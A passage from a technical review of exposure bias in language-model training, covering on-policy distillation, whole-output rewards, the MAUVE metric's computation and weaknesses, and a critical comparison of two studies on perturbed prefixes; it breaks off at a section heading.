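In its replication, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an eight-billion-parameter student on 400,000 teacher-written answers, reaching 60 percent. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 further prompts raised this to 70 percent. The lab estimates that reaching 70 percent with teacher-written answers alone would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It extrapolated this estimate from a trend line and calls it optimistic for training on teacher-written answers.

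Exposure bias explains only part of these results. Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, so distillation's advantage over it must come from something else, most likely the teacher's grading of every token. The advantage over training on teacher-written text also has several possible causes, including the extra training and the direction of the divergence. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) gives the best evidence that the prefixes matter. One experiment used a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher, which had trained on GSM8K, solved 20.5 percent of its test problems, and the student, which had not, solved 14.4 percent. After distillation the student surpassed its teacher, and it did best when it trained on its own answers.

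In an example of on-policy distillation from Thinking Machines Lab, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan is that none are left, but the student treats it as plain arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows naturally from that reasoning. The student therefore learns to avoid the wrong turn, but not how to recover after taking it. In the two-state model, on-policy distillation lowers the leaving rate, and it raises the return rate only if the teacher would itself have backtracked.

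It also relies on the teacher making good predictions after text that the teacher would never write. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses the term "dual exposure biases" for the dilemma between training a student on the teacher's text and training it on the student's own. A weak student makes the problem worse, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher's distribution corrects poor early attempts. Developers usually begin with ordinary training on teacher-written text, as both experiments on AIME did.

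Dhakal and colleagues found that on-policy methods gave better results than training on fixed text but took longer, and that adding their layer-matching method improved the results further. On-policy methods have still spread quickly. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teacher models, each of which graded the student's own answers. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies on-policy training to reasoning models compressed to very few bits per weight.

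Image generators can learn to correct their own deviations without a teacher. A diffusion model for images starts from noise and removes it in steps, and it ordinarily trains only on noised versions of real images. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model take one step of its own, which leaves it slightly off course, and then trains it to head for the real image from there. The real image is still the right destination after a small deviation, so the correct direction can be found with simple geometry. On a test of whether images match their descriptions, *SOAR* scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 for ordinary fine-tuning. This method doesn't carry over to text, because once a model has departed from the original caption by writing "a horse", no calculation on that caption gives the word that should come next.

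### Rewards for whole outputs

Reinforcement learning does not need a correct next token. The model writes a complete output, a program or a person scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable. The model writes every prefix itself, and there is no target token that could be inconsistent with it. The linear barrier for next-token training does not apply to these methods, because their objective is not a sum of token-by-token losses.

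Ranzato and colleagues, who named exposure bias in 2015, trained a model on prefixes it wrote itself. They began with ordinary teacher forcing, then gave the model the true text for the first part of each sequence, let it write the rest, and scored the result. They shortened the true part as training went on, until the model wrote the whole sequence. Minimum risk training, which reduced hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's translation experiments, also scores whole outputs.

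The drawback is weak feedback. If a model answers 21 to an arithmetic problem and scores zero, the score doesn't show which step was wrong. The model must write many answers before training can distinguish good steps from bad ones, which accounts for much of the gap between 17,920 and 1,800 GPU hours. A model can also learn to raise the score without doing the task better. Qin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised an image model's score on the image-matching test from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.78 for their own method, but they warn that optimizing one reward so hard can reduce the variety of the images or their quality in other respects.

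When the data already contain the right choice at each step, rewards may add training time without improving results. Hu and Ji compared S²LMR with a retriever trained by reinforcement learning on its own choices. Both averaged above 95 percent accuracy across tasks at ten million tokens, but S²LMR took 2.25 hours to train on one graphics card, while the other system took 54.4 hours. In open-ended writing, by contrast, a corpus doesn't contain the right choice after a model-written prefix, and the score is hard to define.

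## What MAUVE measures

Perplexity cannot show whether a model's writing drifts, because it covers only prefixes that humans write. It also usually ignores the decoding rule, so GPT-2 has the same perplexity under greedy decoding as under unbiased sampling. Including the decoding rule doesn't help much, because top-k sampling gives most words zero probability, and one such word in the test text makes the perplexity infinite.

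A researcher could instead use a second language model to check that the perplexity of generated text is close to that of human text. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that defeats this check with gibberish. The program draws the first 15 percent of a text at random from the vocabulary, then picks the remaining tokens to bring the perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing.

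Scoring texts one at a time also misses a lack of variety. A model that wrote the same polished restaurant review every time would score well on each one, but its output as a whole would be far less varied than the reviews people write. MAUVE therefore compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the two sets are closer.

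Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE to detect two kinds of error. A model can produce text that people would not write, such as "the time is the time is the time is", or it can be unable to produce text that people would write. Their example of the second is a sentence about visiting Utqiagvik and Nuchalawoyya in Alaska, which a decoder that discards improbable tokens could never produce.

### From texts to histograms

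The computation starts with two piles of text and reduces each to a short list of percentages.

1. Collect human texts and generated texts. Pillutla and colleagues had each model write 5,000 texts of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. Feed each text to a separate language model and keep one vector for the whole text. The usual choice is GPT-2 Large, and the vector is the network's internal state at the last token, a list of 1,280 numbers.
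3. Pool the vectors from both piles and group them with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors in the same cluster.
4. Count the share of human texts in each cluster, and separately the share of generated texts. This gives two histograms over the same clusters.
5. Trace a curve that compares the two histograms, and take the area under it.

MAUVE uses the share of human texts that fall in each cluster, which can be found by counting. It therefore doesn't require the probability that a human would write a given machine-generated text, which is unknown.

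Clustering can hide differences between generated and human texts. Merging outcomes can only lower a KL divergence or leave it unchanged, so the histograms are always at least as close as the full distributions. A score of 1 on the full distributions would mean that the model writes exactly as people do, but on the histograms it means only that the generated texts fall into the clusters in the same proportions as the human ones.

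### The divergence curve and its area

Let $P$ now stand for the human histogram and $Q$ for the model's. Comparing them directly by KL divergence fails as soon as one cluster contains texts from only one pile, because the divergence is then infinite in one direction. Pillutla and colleagues compare each histogram with a mixture of the two instead:

$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

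Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point on the divergence curve,

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a positive scaling constant. The first coordinate falls when the model writes texts that people rarely write, and the second falls when it fails to write texts that people do.

Suppose there are two clusters. Human texts split between them 70 to 30, and the model's texts split evenly. At $\lambda=0.5$ the mixture is (0.6, 0.4), and the two divergences are

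$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.4}=0.0204,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)=0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.4}=0.0216.$$

With $c=1$ the point is therefore (0.980, 0.979). As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the mixture approaches the model's histogram and the point moves to (1, 0.921), where the second coordinate depends only on the forward KL divergence. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the point moves to (0.917, 1), where the first coordinate depends only on the reverse KL divergence. MAUVE is the area under the curve, so it depends on both divergences and on the comparisons at all intermediate values of $\lambda$.

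The area depends heavily on $c$:

| Histograms | MAUVE with $c=1$ | MAUVE with $c=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.999 | 0.975 |
| No cluster in common | 0.5 | 0.004 |

When the piles share no cluster, the curve's points are $\big((1-\lambda)^c,\lambda^c\big)$, and for a whole number $c$ the area is $(c!)^2/(2c)!$, the lowest possible score. Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE can be highly robust to the choice of embedding, clustering and scaling. Changing $c$ may well leave a ranking of models unchanged, but it changes the scores, so scores computed with different settings are not comparable.

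MAUVE is also least sensitive when the generated text is already good, because near the top of the scale the shortfall from 1 grows with roughly the square of the divergence. Sampling noise makes this worse. If each pile has 5,000 texts spread over 500 equal clusters, a cluster holds about ten texts from each pile, give or take three, even if the same people wrote both piles. With $c=5$, comparing human text with human text in this way would give a score of about 0.97, so a model that scored 0.97 under these conditions would already match human text on this measure.

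### What the score registers

Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on known effects of text length, model size and decoding rule, and found that it tracked them better than earlier metrics did. It scored text from larger models as closer to human text and gave greedy decoding a low score. It also agreed better with human judgments of quality than the earlier metrics did.

Their curves show trade-offs that the area alone can hide. For a small version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, they compared unbiased sampling with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. Nucleus sampling produced slightly less text that people would not write, but it also covered less of the range of human writing.

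In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell showed that the divergence between cluster histograms poorly approximates the divergence between the distributions of texts, and that ordinary divergences computed on the same clusters may work as well as MAUVE or better. They described MAUVE as "right for the wrong reasons". Their probing experiments suggested that the clusters reflect syntax and coherence and largely ignore surface features. A longer 2023 paper by Pillutla and other researchers, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, extended the method to several divergences and several ways of estimating them, and found that the resulting scores also agree with human judgments. This finding largely supports the earlier criticism that MAUVE's success depends mostly on the embedding and the clusters, with the area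 under the curve being one reasonable summary among several.

MAUVE responds to coherence, which makes it useful for studying drift, but it represents each text as a single vector, which can hold only limited information. In *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia text and published some of their output. The plain model scored between 0.92 and 0.95 depending on its size, close to the maximum of 1. Yet when given the opening of an article on the European lobster, it put the animal in Bovidae, the cattle family. It then described the lobster's body as both shorter and longer, wrote "0.71 to" dozens of times in a row, and returned to ordinary sentences about lobsters.

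One sample doesn't show how common such failures were among the 241 texts in the pile. A text like this could plausibly land in a human cluster because it has the subject, vocabulary and measurements of an article about an animal, and its ending looks normal. The embedding comes from the network's state at the last token, so a loop that ends well before that point may have little effect on it. False statements probably affect it even less, since a wrong family name appears in the same kind of sentence as the right one. MAUVE would therefore be poor at detecting confident errors that a model makes early and then continues consistently.

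### Which human texts serve as the reference

A MAUVE score depends on which human texts serve as the reference, because web text, news and encyclopedia articles differ in ways unrelated to quality. For example, *Projected Autoregression* (Naparstek, 2026) presents a model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The model predicts a point in embedding space and then takes the nearest real token. It scored 0.849 against FineWeb and 0.452 against OpenWebText, another collection of web pages.

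The score of a model that Naparstek decoded by nucleus sampling moved in the opposite direction, from 0.869 against FineWeb to 0.993 against OpenWebText. This comparison is less clean because the OpenWebText figure comes from the original model and the FineWeb figure from a version with further training. Naparstek concludes that scores are meaningful only relative to the model's training corpus.

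Even with one reference corpus, MAUVE scores in the same paper differ between the main results and the appendix. Greedy decoding scores 0.218 against FineWeb in the main results and 0.749 in the appendix. Nucleus sampling with a 95 percent cutoff scores higher than Naparstek's method in the main results (0.946 to 0.849) but lower in the appendix (0.832 to 0.849). The main experiments used only 50 prompts, which is very little data for a clustering algorithm.

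Lu and colleagues found an even larger effect of the corpus. Their plain 124-million-parameter model scored 0.932 when they trained and tested it on Wikipedia text and 0.101 when they trained and tested it on FineWeb, in both cases continuing a 20-token prompt for about a thousand tokens. They report that generation from such a short prompt degenerated on FineWeb, the noisier corpus, for every method they tried. The two scores are not quite comparable because they were computed on different numbers of texts, about 200 for Wikipedia and 1,000 for FineWeb. A MAUVE score is very hard to interpret without its reference corpus and sample size.

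### Where the texts are cut

MAUVE scores depend on text length, so researchers usually cut human and generated texts to the same number of tokens. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues, 2024) compared decoding rules for GPT-2 on news, Wikipedia articles and stories, and its conclusions about which rule was best changed with the cutoff. The number of usable texts also changed substantially, presumably because texts shorter than the cutoff are dropped. If so, a longer cutoff selects for decoders and prompts that produce long texts.

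Garces Arias and colleagues also found that human readers can disagree with MAUVE. They tested two versions of contrastive search, which picks a probable next token but penalizes tokens that are too similar to the text so far. The ordinary version uses a fixed penalty, while the other, called DoubleExp, adjusts the penalty at every step according to how uncertain the model is. DoubleExp scored higher on MAUVE for all three kinds of text, with 0.907 to 0.875 on news, for example. The researchers then gave five native English speakers 240 pairs of continuations. The raters judged the ordinary version more coherent in 48 percent of comparisons and DoubleExp more coherent in 16 percent. For fluency, the figures were 28 and 10 percent.

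Some disagreement between MAUVE and human raters is expected. A rater who compares two continuations of one prompt can see bad sentences but can't tell that a decoder never writes some kinds of text, which lowers its MAUVE score. A decoder that sticks to safe, coherent sentences can therefore please raters and still score lower. In work on exposure bias, raters are better at noticing that a text has gone wrong, while MAUVE is better for detecting that a fix has made all the texts alike.

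### Variation between runs

MAUVE scores can differ more between repeated runs of an experiment than between the methods being compared. *Lost in Interpolation* (Nigam, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) scored small diffusion language models on 5,000 texts per configuration, with three random seeds each. For the standard model at 256 generation steps, the three MAUVE scores were 0.021, 0.015 and 0.017, so the highest was 40 percent above the lowest. The perplexity of the same texts under a larger GPT-2 model varied by about 0.25 percent.

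K-means starts from a random guess, and different starting points can lead to different clusters. Nigam and colleagues did not set a separate seed for the MAUVE program, and they suspect that this explains part of the spread in scores. They did not test this, though rescoring the same texts with several clustering seeds would be enough. In their design, a new seed also changes the generated texts, so the causes can't be told apart.

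Another problem is that these scores are very low. Nigam and colleagues report that their method doubled the standard model's MAUVE at this setting, from 0.018 to 0.035. Unrelated piles score 0.004 with $c=5$ and good text scores above 0.9, so both figures indicate that the generated text hardly overlaps with human text. The improvement may be real, since perplexity improved as well, but it looks large because it is a ratio of two scores near the floor.

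Scores also vary widely near the top of the scale. Lu and colleagues' smallest plain model averaged 0.923 across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.046, and some of their other settings had standard deviations above 0.1. A difference of 0.02 between two training methods, each run once, would be no evidence that either is better.

### Real text inside the scored passage

Models usually start from a human-written prompt, and including that prompt in the scored text can greatly change the MAUVE score. One of Lu and colleagues' comparison models learned to predict tokens in a random order and failed at ordinary English. It scored 0.007 when it wrote nearly the whole text. When it filled in only the middle, with at most 20 percent of the text supplied from the real article at the beginning and end, it scored 0.67. With up to 60 percent supplied, it scored 0.95, the highest of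 any model on that task, although its samples were still incoherent.

Lu and colleagues explain that the real passages at either end dominate the score. The real ending probably counts most, because the embedding comes from the last token. When they scattered the real tokens through the text, the same model scored only 0.14. Amin, Gao and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Consistent Diffusion Language Models*, where they asked models to restore texts that kept half their original tokens. They computed MAUVE but called it "over-saturated" for the task and relied on other measures.

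If MAUVE scores the prompt along with the continuation, a human-written prompt raises the score because it is human text, whether or not it helps the model write. This effect is small when the prompt is 35 tokens of a 1,024-token text, as in Pillutla and colleagues' tests on web text. It would be larger with a 100-token prompt followed by 100 generated tokens, or in a prefix-swap experiment like He and colleagues' if the prefix were scored too.

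### A fair test of exposure bias

A single MAUVE score for whole texts cannot separate exposure bias from ordinary next-token error. If one training method scores 0.90 and another 0.93, the higher-scoring model may recover faster from its own mistakes, or it may predict better after every kind of prefix.

Scoring by position helps to distinguish these explanations. The researcher cuts the human and generated texts into windows of, for example, 200 tokens and compares the generated and human windows at each position. Suppose that ordinary training scores 0.93 on the first window and 0.80 on the fifth. A method that scores 0.93 and 0.88 has reduced the drift, while one that scores 0.95 and 0.82 has mainly improved the model throughout. Cutting the texts before embedding them also keeps a normal ending from hiding a loop in the middle. A prefix swap at the same positions would show whether the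 model's own prefixes cause the drop.

The texts should come from unbiased sampling, since other decoding rules can hide drift or cause repetitive loops. Those rules are worth testing afterwards because people use them, but every model should be tested with the same settings.

Every comparison also has to use the same set of human reference texts, drawn from the corpus that the models trained on, and the same number of texts, clusters and tokens. Scoring a separate set of human texts in the same way shows how high the score could go in each window. It would be sensible to choose the training method's settings, such as the perturbation intensity, on texts that are not used for the final scores.

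Each set of seeds should vary only one source of randomness. Several training runs show whether a method helps reliably, several batches of samples from one model show the noise in generation, and several clusterings of one batch show the noise in MAUVE itself. Effects as small as those in the prefix swaps by He and colleagues would probably be undetectable within the spread that Lu and colleagues observed. A null result from MAUVE would therefore be weak evidence that a method does nothing, and a gain would have to be several times the spread between runs to be good evidence that a method helps.

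## Whether perturbed prefixes improve generated text

The most direct evidence comes from two May 2026 papers by overlapping groups of researchers, and the second largely failed to reproduce the first one's result. Cen and colleagues inserted a few synonyms into prefixes during both training and generation, and their models' text came closer to human text as measured by MAUVE. Cen, Gu and colleagues then reran the method as a baseline for their learned perturbations, and MAUVE scores hardly changed.

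### The first test

Cen and colleagues fine-tuned three small pretrained models on WikiText-2, which contains 600 Wikipedia articles and about 2.1 million tokens. The models were Meta's OPT-125M (125 million parameters), GPT-2, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters). Each model was given the first 20 tokens of a human text and generated the next 80 by unbiased sampling. For stories, the prompt had 35 tokens. They drew 20 continuations of each prompt and averaged the MAUVE scores.

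They scored the continuations against four sets of human text. WikiText-2 and the larger WikiText-103 come from Wikipedia, WebText consists of web pages, and WritingPrompts contains stories from a Reddit forum.

The perturbed models competed with ordinary maximum likelihood and with four other training objectives. One of these is the earth mover objective that Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) proposed in *EMO*. It penalizes probability on wrong words according to how far they are in meaning from the right one, so "happy" costs little where the author wrote "glad". MixCE mixes the usual loss with an approximation of the reverse one, and the other two objectives use total variation distance and squared error (the Brier score). These are the MAUVE scores for OPT-125M:

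| Training objective | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Earth mover | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| MixCE | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Total variation | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Maximum likelihood with perturbed prefixes | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

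Perturbation scored highest in every comparison across the three models except WebText with GPT-2, where the earth mover objective scored slightly higher. It also raised ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a generated text shares with the human continuation. With OPT-125M, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.38 to 0.41 on both Wikipedia sets, from 0.37 to 0.39 on WebText and from 0.36 to 0.38 on stories.

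The largest standard error of any MAUVE score in the comparison was 0.048. If both WebText scores for OPT-125M had that error, the standard error of their difference would be 0.068, and the gain of 0.12 would be less than twice that. Under the same assumption, the gain of 0.07 on WikiText-2 would be about equal to its standard error. Most of the errors are presumably smaller, but if they come only from repeated sampling, they leave out the variation between training runs. The spread that Nigam and colleagues found between separately trained models suggests that this variation can be large.

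One of the four test sets is probably a duplicate. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced both WikiText collections and gave them the same 60 test articles. The larger collection has about 50 times as much training text, but Cen and colleagues trained only on the smaller one. The two versions of the test articles differ only in how many rare words a marker replaces, about 2.6 percent of tokens in WikiText-2 and 0.4 percent in WikiText-103. In the follow-up, the scores on the two sets are identical to the last digit for every model and method.

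If Cen and colleagues also used the test articles, their two Wikipedia columns contain scores for the same model against the same articles, and the gaps between them are a rough measure of noise. For OPT-125M the gap averages 0.023 and reaches 0.04, though the rare-word markers may account for some of it. The gain of 0.07 is therefore two to three times the typical gap, but its appearance in both columns counts as only one result. WikiText-103 is also not a test outside the training domain, although Cen and colleagues list it as one.

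### Synonyms, deletions and intensity

Cen and colleagues compared three kinds of perturbation at an intensity of 0.025. On WebText, GPT-2 scored about 0.50 without perturbation, 0.664 with synonym replacement, 0.671 with random word deletion, and 0.695 with synonym insertion.

Deletion did as well as synonym replacement, even though it involves no synonyms. The best and worst of the three methods differ by 0.031, less than the largest standard error in the main comparison. Closeness in meaning is central to the motivation for the method, but it seems to have contributed little here. Deletion is an imperfect control, since a missing word differs from a wrong one. Inserting unrelated words at the same rate would be a closer control, because only the meaning of the inserted words would change.

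Cen and colleagues chose the intensity of 0.025 by its scores on WebText, so the comparison on that test set favors their method. If all seven settings they tried were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.048, the best score would beat the average by about 0.065 through luck. The choice should affect the other test sets much less. The gains there were 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.02 on stories.

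On artificial data, the benefit kept growing with perturbation intensity, but on real text Cen and colleagues chose an intensity near the low end of their range. The artificial texts probably tolerate more perturbation because each token depends only on the one before it. In real text, altering 40 percent of the words destroys much of the information a model needs to predict the next one.

The WebText results for GPT-2 are also inconsistent. With inserted synonyms at 0.025, the model scores 0.57 in the main comparison and 0.695 in the comparison of perturbation types, apparently with the same setup. The baseline scores differ much less, at 0.47 and about 0.50. Perturbation therefore raised GPT-2's score by 0.10 or by nearly twice as much, depending on which comparison is right.

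### Perturbing only during training

In an ablation, Cen and colleagues trained on perturbed prefixes and generated from clean ones. This did not beat ordinary training.

The ablation result matters more for exposure bias than any of the gains. If training on perturbed prefixes teaches a network to recover from errors, the network should continue its own flawed text better, even if its prefix is not perturbed again during generation. The ablation gives no evidence that the network learned to recover.

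This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because MAUVE is noisy enough to miss one. The stray synonyms that models learn to write from perturbed texts could also cancel a modest improvement in recovery.

It is also unclear from the ablation why the full method worked. During generation the prefix grows from 20 tokens to 99, so at an intensity of 0.025 it contains only about 1.5 inserted synonyms on average. It is surprising that so small a change would raise the gain from zero to 0.12. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on a small corpus makes a model overconfident, and altering the prefix afresh before drawing each token spreads its predictions out a little. If so, sampling from the ordinary model at a temperature slightly above 1 might give a similar gain, and the gain would have nothing to do with recovery from errors.

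### The follow-up

Cen, Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, OPT, GPT-Neo and Qwen3, on WikiText-2 and generated 80 tokens by unbiased sampling. All their prompts were 20 tokens long, and they sampled five times per prompt. They added two test sets that are very unlike English encyclopedia articles: CodeParrot, which contains computer code from GitHub, and GermanQuAD, which contains passages from German Wikipedia. The table gives their MAUVE scores, with one column for the two identical Wikipedia sets. "Inserted or replaced words" is the discrete method from the first paper, and the learned perturbations include the debiasing term.

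| Model and training | WikiText | WebText | WritingPrompts | CodeParrot | GermanQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| OPT, inserted or replaced words | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| OPT, NEFTune | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| OPT, learned | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3, ordinary | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3, inserted or replaced words | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
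| Qwen3, NEFTune | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, learned | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| GPT-Neo, ordinary | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| GPT-Neo, inserted or replaced words | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| GPT-Neo, NEFTune | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| GPT-Neo, learned | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Compared with ordinary training, the discrete method raised six of the 15 scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. Its only large gain was for OPT on German text. For OPT on WebText, the gain was 0.12 in the first paper and 0.01 in the follow-up.

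In the first paper, perturbation raised OPT's ROUGE-1 score on Wikipedia text by 0.03, and no standard error exceeded 0.001. In the follow-up, perturbation changed OPT's score from 0.382 to 0.381 and Qwen3's from 0.391 to 0.388, and left GPT-Neo's at 0.390. The original gain was about thirty standard errors, so the disagreement is probably due to a change in the setup rather than chance.

The follow-up dropped the clean copy of the corpus, halved the perturbation intensity, cut the maximum input from 256 tokens to 64, and halved the batch size from 32 texts to 16. A full input therefore contained 0.8 altered tokens on average, compared with 6.4 in the first paper's altered copy of the corpus. Predictions late in an altered text followed several altered tokens in the first paper, while many predictions in the follow-up followed none.

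The first paper trained its ordinary models on two clean copies of each sentence. This makes the comparison fair in terms of computation, but it also doubles how often those models see each sentence in exactly the same form. If repetition hurts, perturbation would look good partly because it makes the second copy different from the first. The follow-up trained its discrete models on a single altered copy, so there was less repetition for perturbation to reduce. Neither paper varied these settings one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation.

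### Forgetting less about other kinds of text

NEFTune and the learned perturbations both raised the WebText score of all three models, the learned perturbations by 0.21 to 0.33. On Wikipedia text, the learned perturbations lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.26. Cen, Gu and colleagues suggest that perturbation encourages exploration beyond the training distribution but makes the generated text somewhat less similar to it. A simpler explanation is that their models changed less during fine-tuning.

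All three models were pretrained on huge amounts of text before being fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles makes a model write like an encyclopedia and lose some of its ability to write other kinds of text. A method that weakens fine-tuning would therefore raise scores on web pages and lower them on Wikipedia, even if it did not help the model handle unfamiliar prefixes.

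The learned method weakens fine-tuning. It trains only the adapter and the perturbation network, while the baselines train every parameter. The adapter's learning rate is also 40 times lower than the baselines' for GPT-Neo, 50 times lower for Qwen3 and 100 times lower for OPT, although developers normally give adapters a higher learning rate than they use for full fine-tuning. An adapter initially leaves the model's output unchanged, and the usual optimizer moves each of its parameters by at most roughly the learning rate per step. One pass through WikiText-2 takes about 2,000 steps in this setup, so at GPT-Neo's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, an adapter parameter could move by at most about 0.0001.

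The scores on code also fit this explanation. GPT-Neo scored 0.18 on CodeParrot after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.58 after fine-tuning with learned perturbations. It could not have learned to write programs from perturbed Wikipedia articles, so it must have had this ability already, and ordinary fine-tuning must have damaged it. Qwen3 scored 0.50 on code after ordinary fine-tuning and slightly lower with learned perturbations.

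Merity and colleagues split numbers in the WikiText articles with a special symbol, so that "8,600" became "8 @,@ 600". Hyphenated words are split similarly, with "@-@", and such symbols are rare in other text. In the published samples, when given the opening of a German article about ASCII, GPT-Neo wrote "@-@" after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the discrete method, but used no such symbols after fine-tuning with NEFTune or learned perturbations. One sample per method is weak evidence, but the difference would be expected if the last two models had absorbed less of WikiText-2.

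The debiasing term made almost no difference to MAUVE, changing scores by at most 0.02. For the German article, the models trained with and without the term produced identical continuations. Sampling with the same random numbers gives identical text only when two models make nearly identical predictions, which again suggests that neither had moved far from its starting point.

NEFTune's results are harder to explain, because it adjusts every parameter at the same learning rate as ordinary fine-tuning. If its intensity is the α in the formula by Jain and colleagues, the noise was far too weak to change much, yet GPT-Neo's WebText score rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and its Wikipedia score fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Either the intensity has some other meaning here, or another difference between the training programs caused these changes. GPT-Neo's NEFTune scores also almost match those of the learned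 method on Wikipedia, web pages and stories. Two such different perturbations would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if the perturbations were causing the changes.

Two controls would largely settle whether the learned perturbations caused the gain. One is the pretrained model without fine-tuning, and the other is the same adapter trained at the same low learning rate on clean prefixes. If either scored about 0.67 on WebText, the gain could not be attributed to the perturbations.

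### A second ablation with the opposite result

Cen, Gu and colleagues also separated perturbation in training from perturbation in generation. They compared four versions of GPT-Neo and OPT on GermanQuAD, over 50 repetitions: no perturbation, learned perturbations in training only, in generation only, and in both. Perturbing in both gave the best average scores, clearly better than the versions without perturbation in training but only a little better than the training-only version. Most of the gain therefore came from perturbing during training, whereas in the first paper training-only perturbation produced no gain.

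The two ablations test different perturbations, so both results could be right. A learned shift in the embeddings might teach a network something that a few inserted synonyms do not. But the follow-up's training-only version is a variant of the learned method. If it kept the adapter and the low learning rate, while the version without perturbation had the usual full fine-tuning, the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of perturbation from that of lighter fine-tuning. This is less of a problem for the first ablation because Cen and colleagues trained every method at the same learning rate.

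GermanQuAD is also a poor dataset for an ablation. With GPT-Neo, all the methods have MAUVE scores between 0.94 and 0.97, which leaves almost no room for differences. The model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.94, but its sample is close to gibberish and mentions Japan and Canada in the middle of a sentence about the Unicode standard. MAUVE usually takes its embeddings from a language model trained mostly on English, so most German text may fall into the same few clusters regardless of quality.

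ROUGE-1 gives a different ranking for GPT-Neo on this test set. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.342, the learned method scores 0.344 without debiasing and 0.323 with it, and the discrete method scores 0.317. OPT has more room for improvement, since its MAUVE score with ordinary fine-tuning is only 0.47. For OPT, the learned method does better on both measures, raising ROUGE-1 from 0.310 to 0.341.

### Overfitting, unfamiliar subjects and drift

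Forgetting doesn't explain the first paper's gains on Wikipedia text, since a model that had learned less of WikiText-2 should imitate it less well. Overfitting is a better candidate because the corpus has only 600 articles. Ren and colleagues, whose setup Cen and colleagues followed, made three passes over their training text. If Cen and colleagues did the same with their doubled corpus, the ordinary model would have seen each sentence six times. Perturbation would then help by making exact phrases harder to memorize, which is how Schmidt explained all such remedies.

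Some evidence from Ren and colleagues suggests that overfitting is not the main thing that holds the MAUVE score down. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and, separately, on WikiText-103, which has 50 times as much training text, and tested both models on the same articles. The larger corpus should have helped if overfitting were the main problem, but the first model scored 0.775 and the second 0.771. However, Ren and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text, which protects against overfitting, so overfitting could have a larger effect in a study without this safeguard.

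Their results also show why the WebText and WritingPrompts scores in the first paper are so low. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each kind of text, and with ordinary maximum likelihood OPT-125M scored 0.75 on WebText and 0.84 on WritingPrompts. When Cen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Wikipedia alone, it scored 0.44 and 0.11. Most of the gap must come from a difference in style and subject that is present from the first sentence. Perturbation raised the WritingPrompts score from 0.11 to 0.13, but the model was still hardly writing stories.

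Results for the earth mover objective suggest that gains of this size may not carry over to another laboratory. Ren and colleagues found that it raised OPT-125M's score on WikiText-2 from 0.772 to 0.829, averaged over three seeds, and judged the difference highly significant. When Cen and colleagues ran it on the same model and corpus, it scored 0.80, below the 0.83 of maximum likelihood. The gain from perturbation on the same test was 0.07, only slightly larger than the 0.057 gain that Cen and colleagues did not reproduce.

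### Eighty tokens

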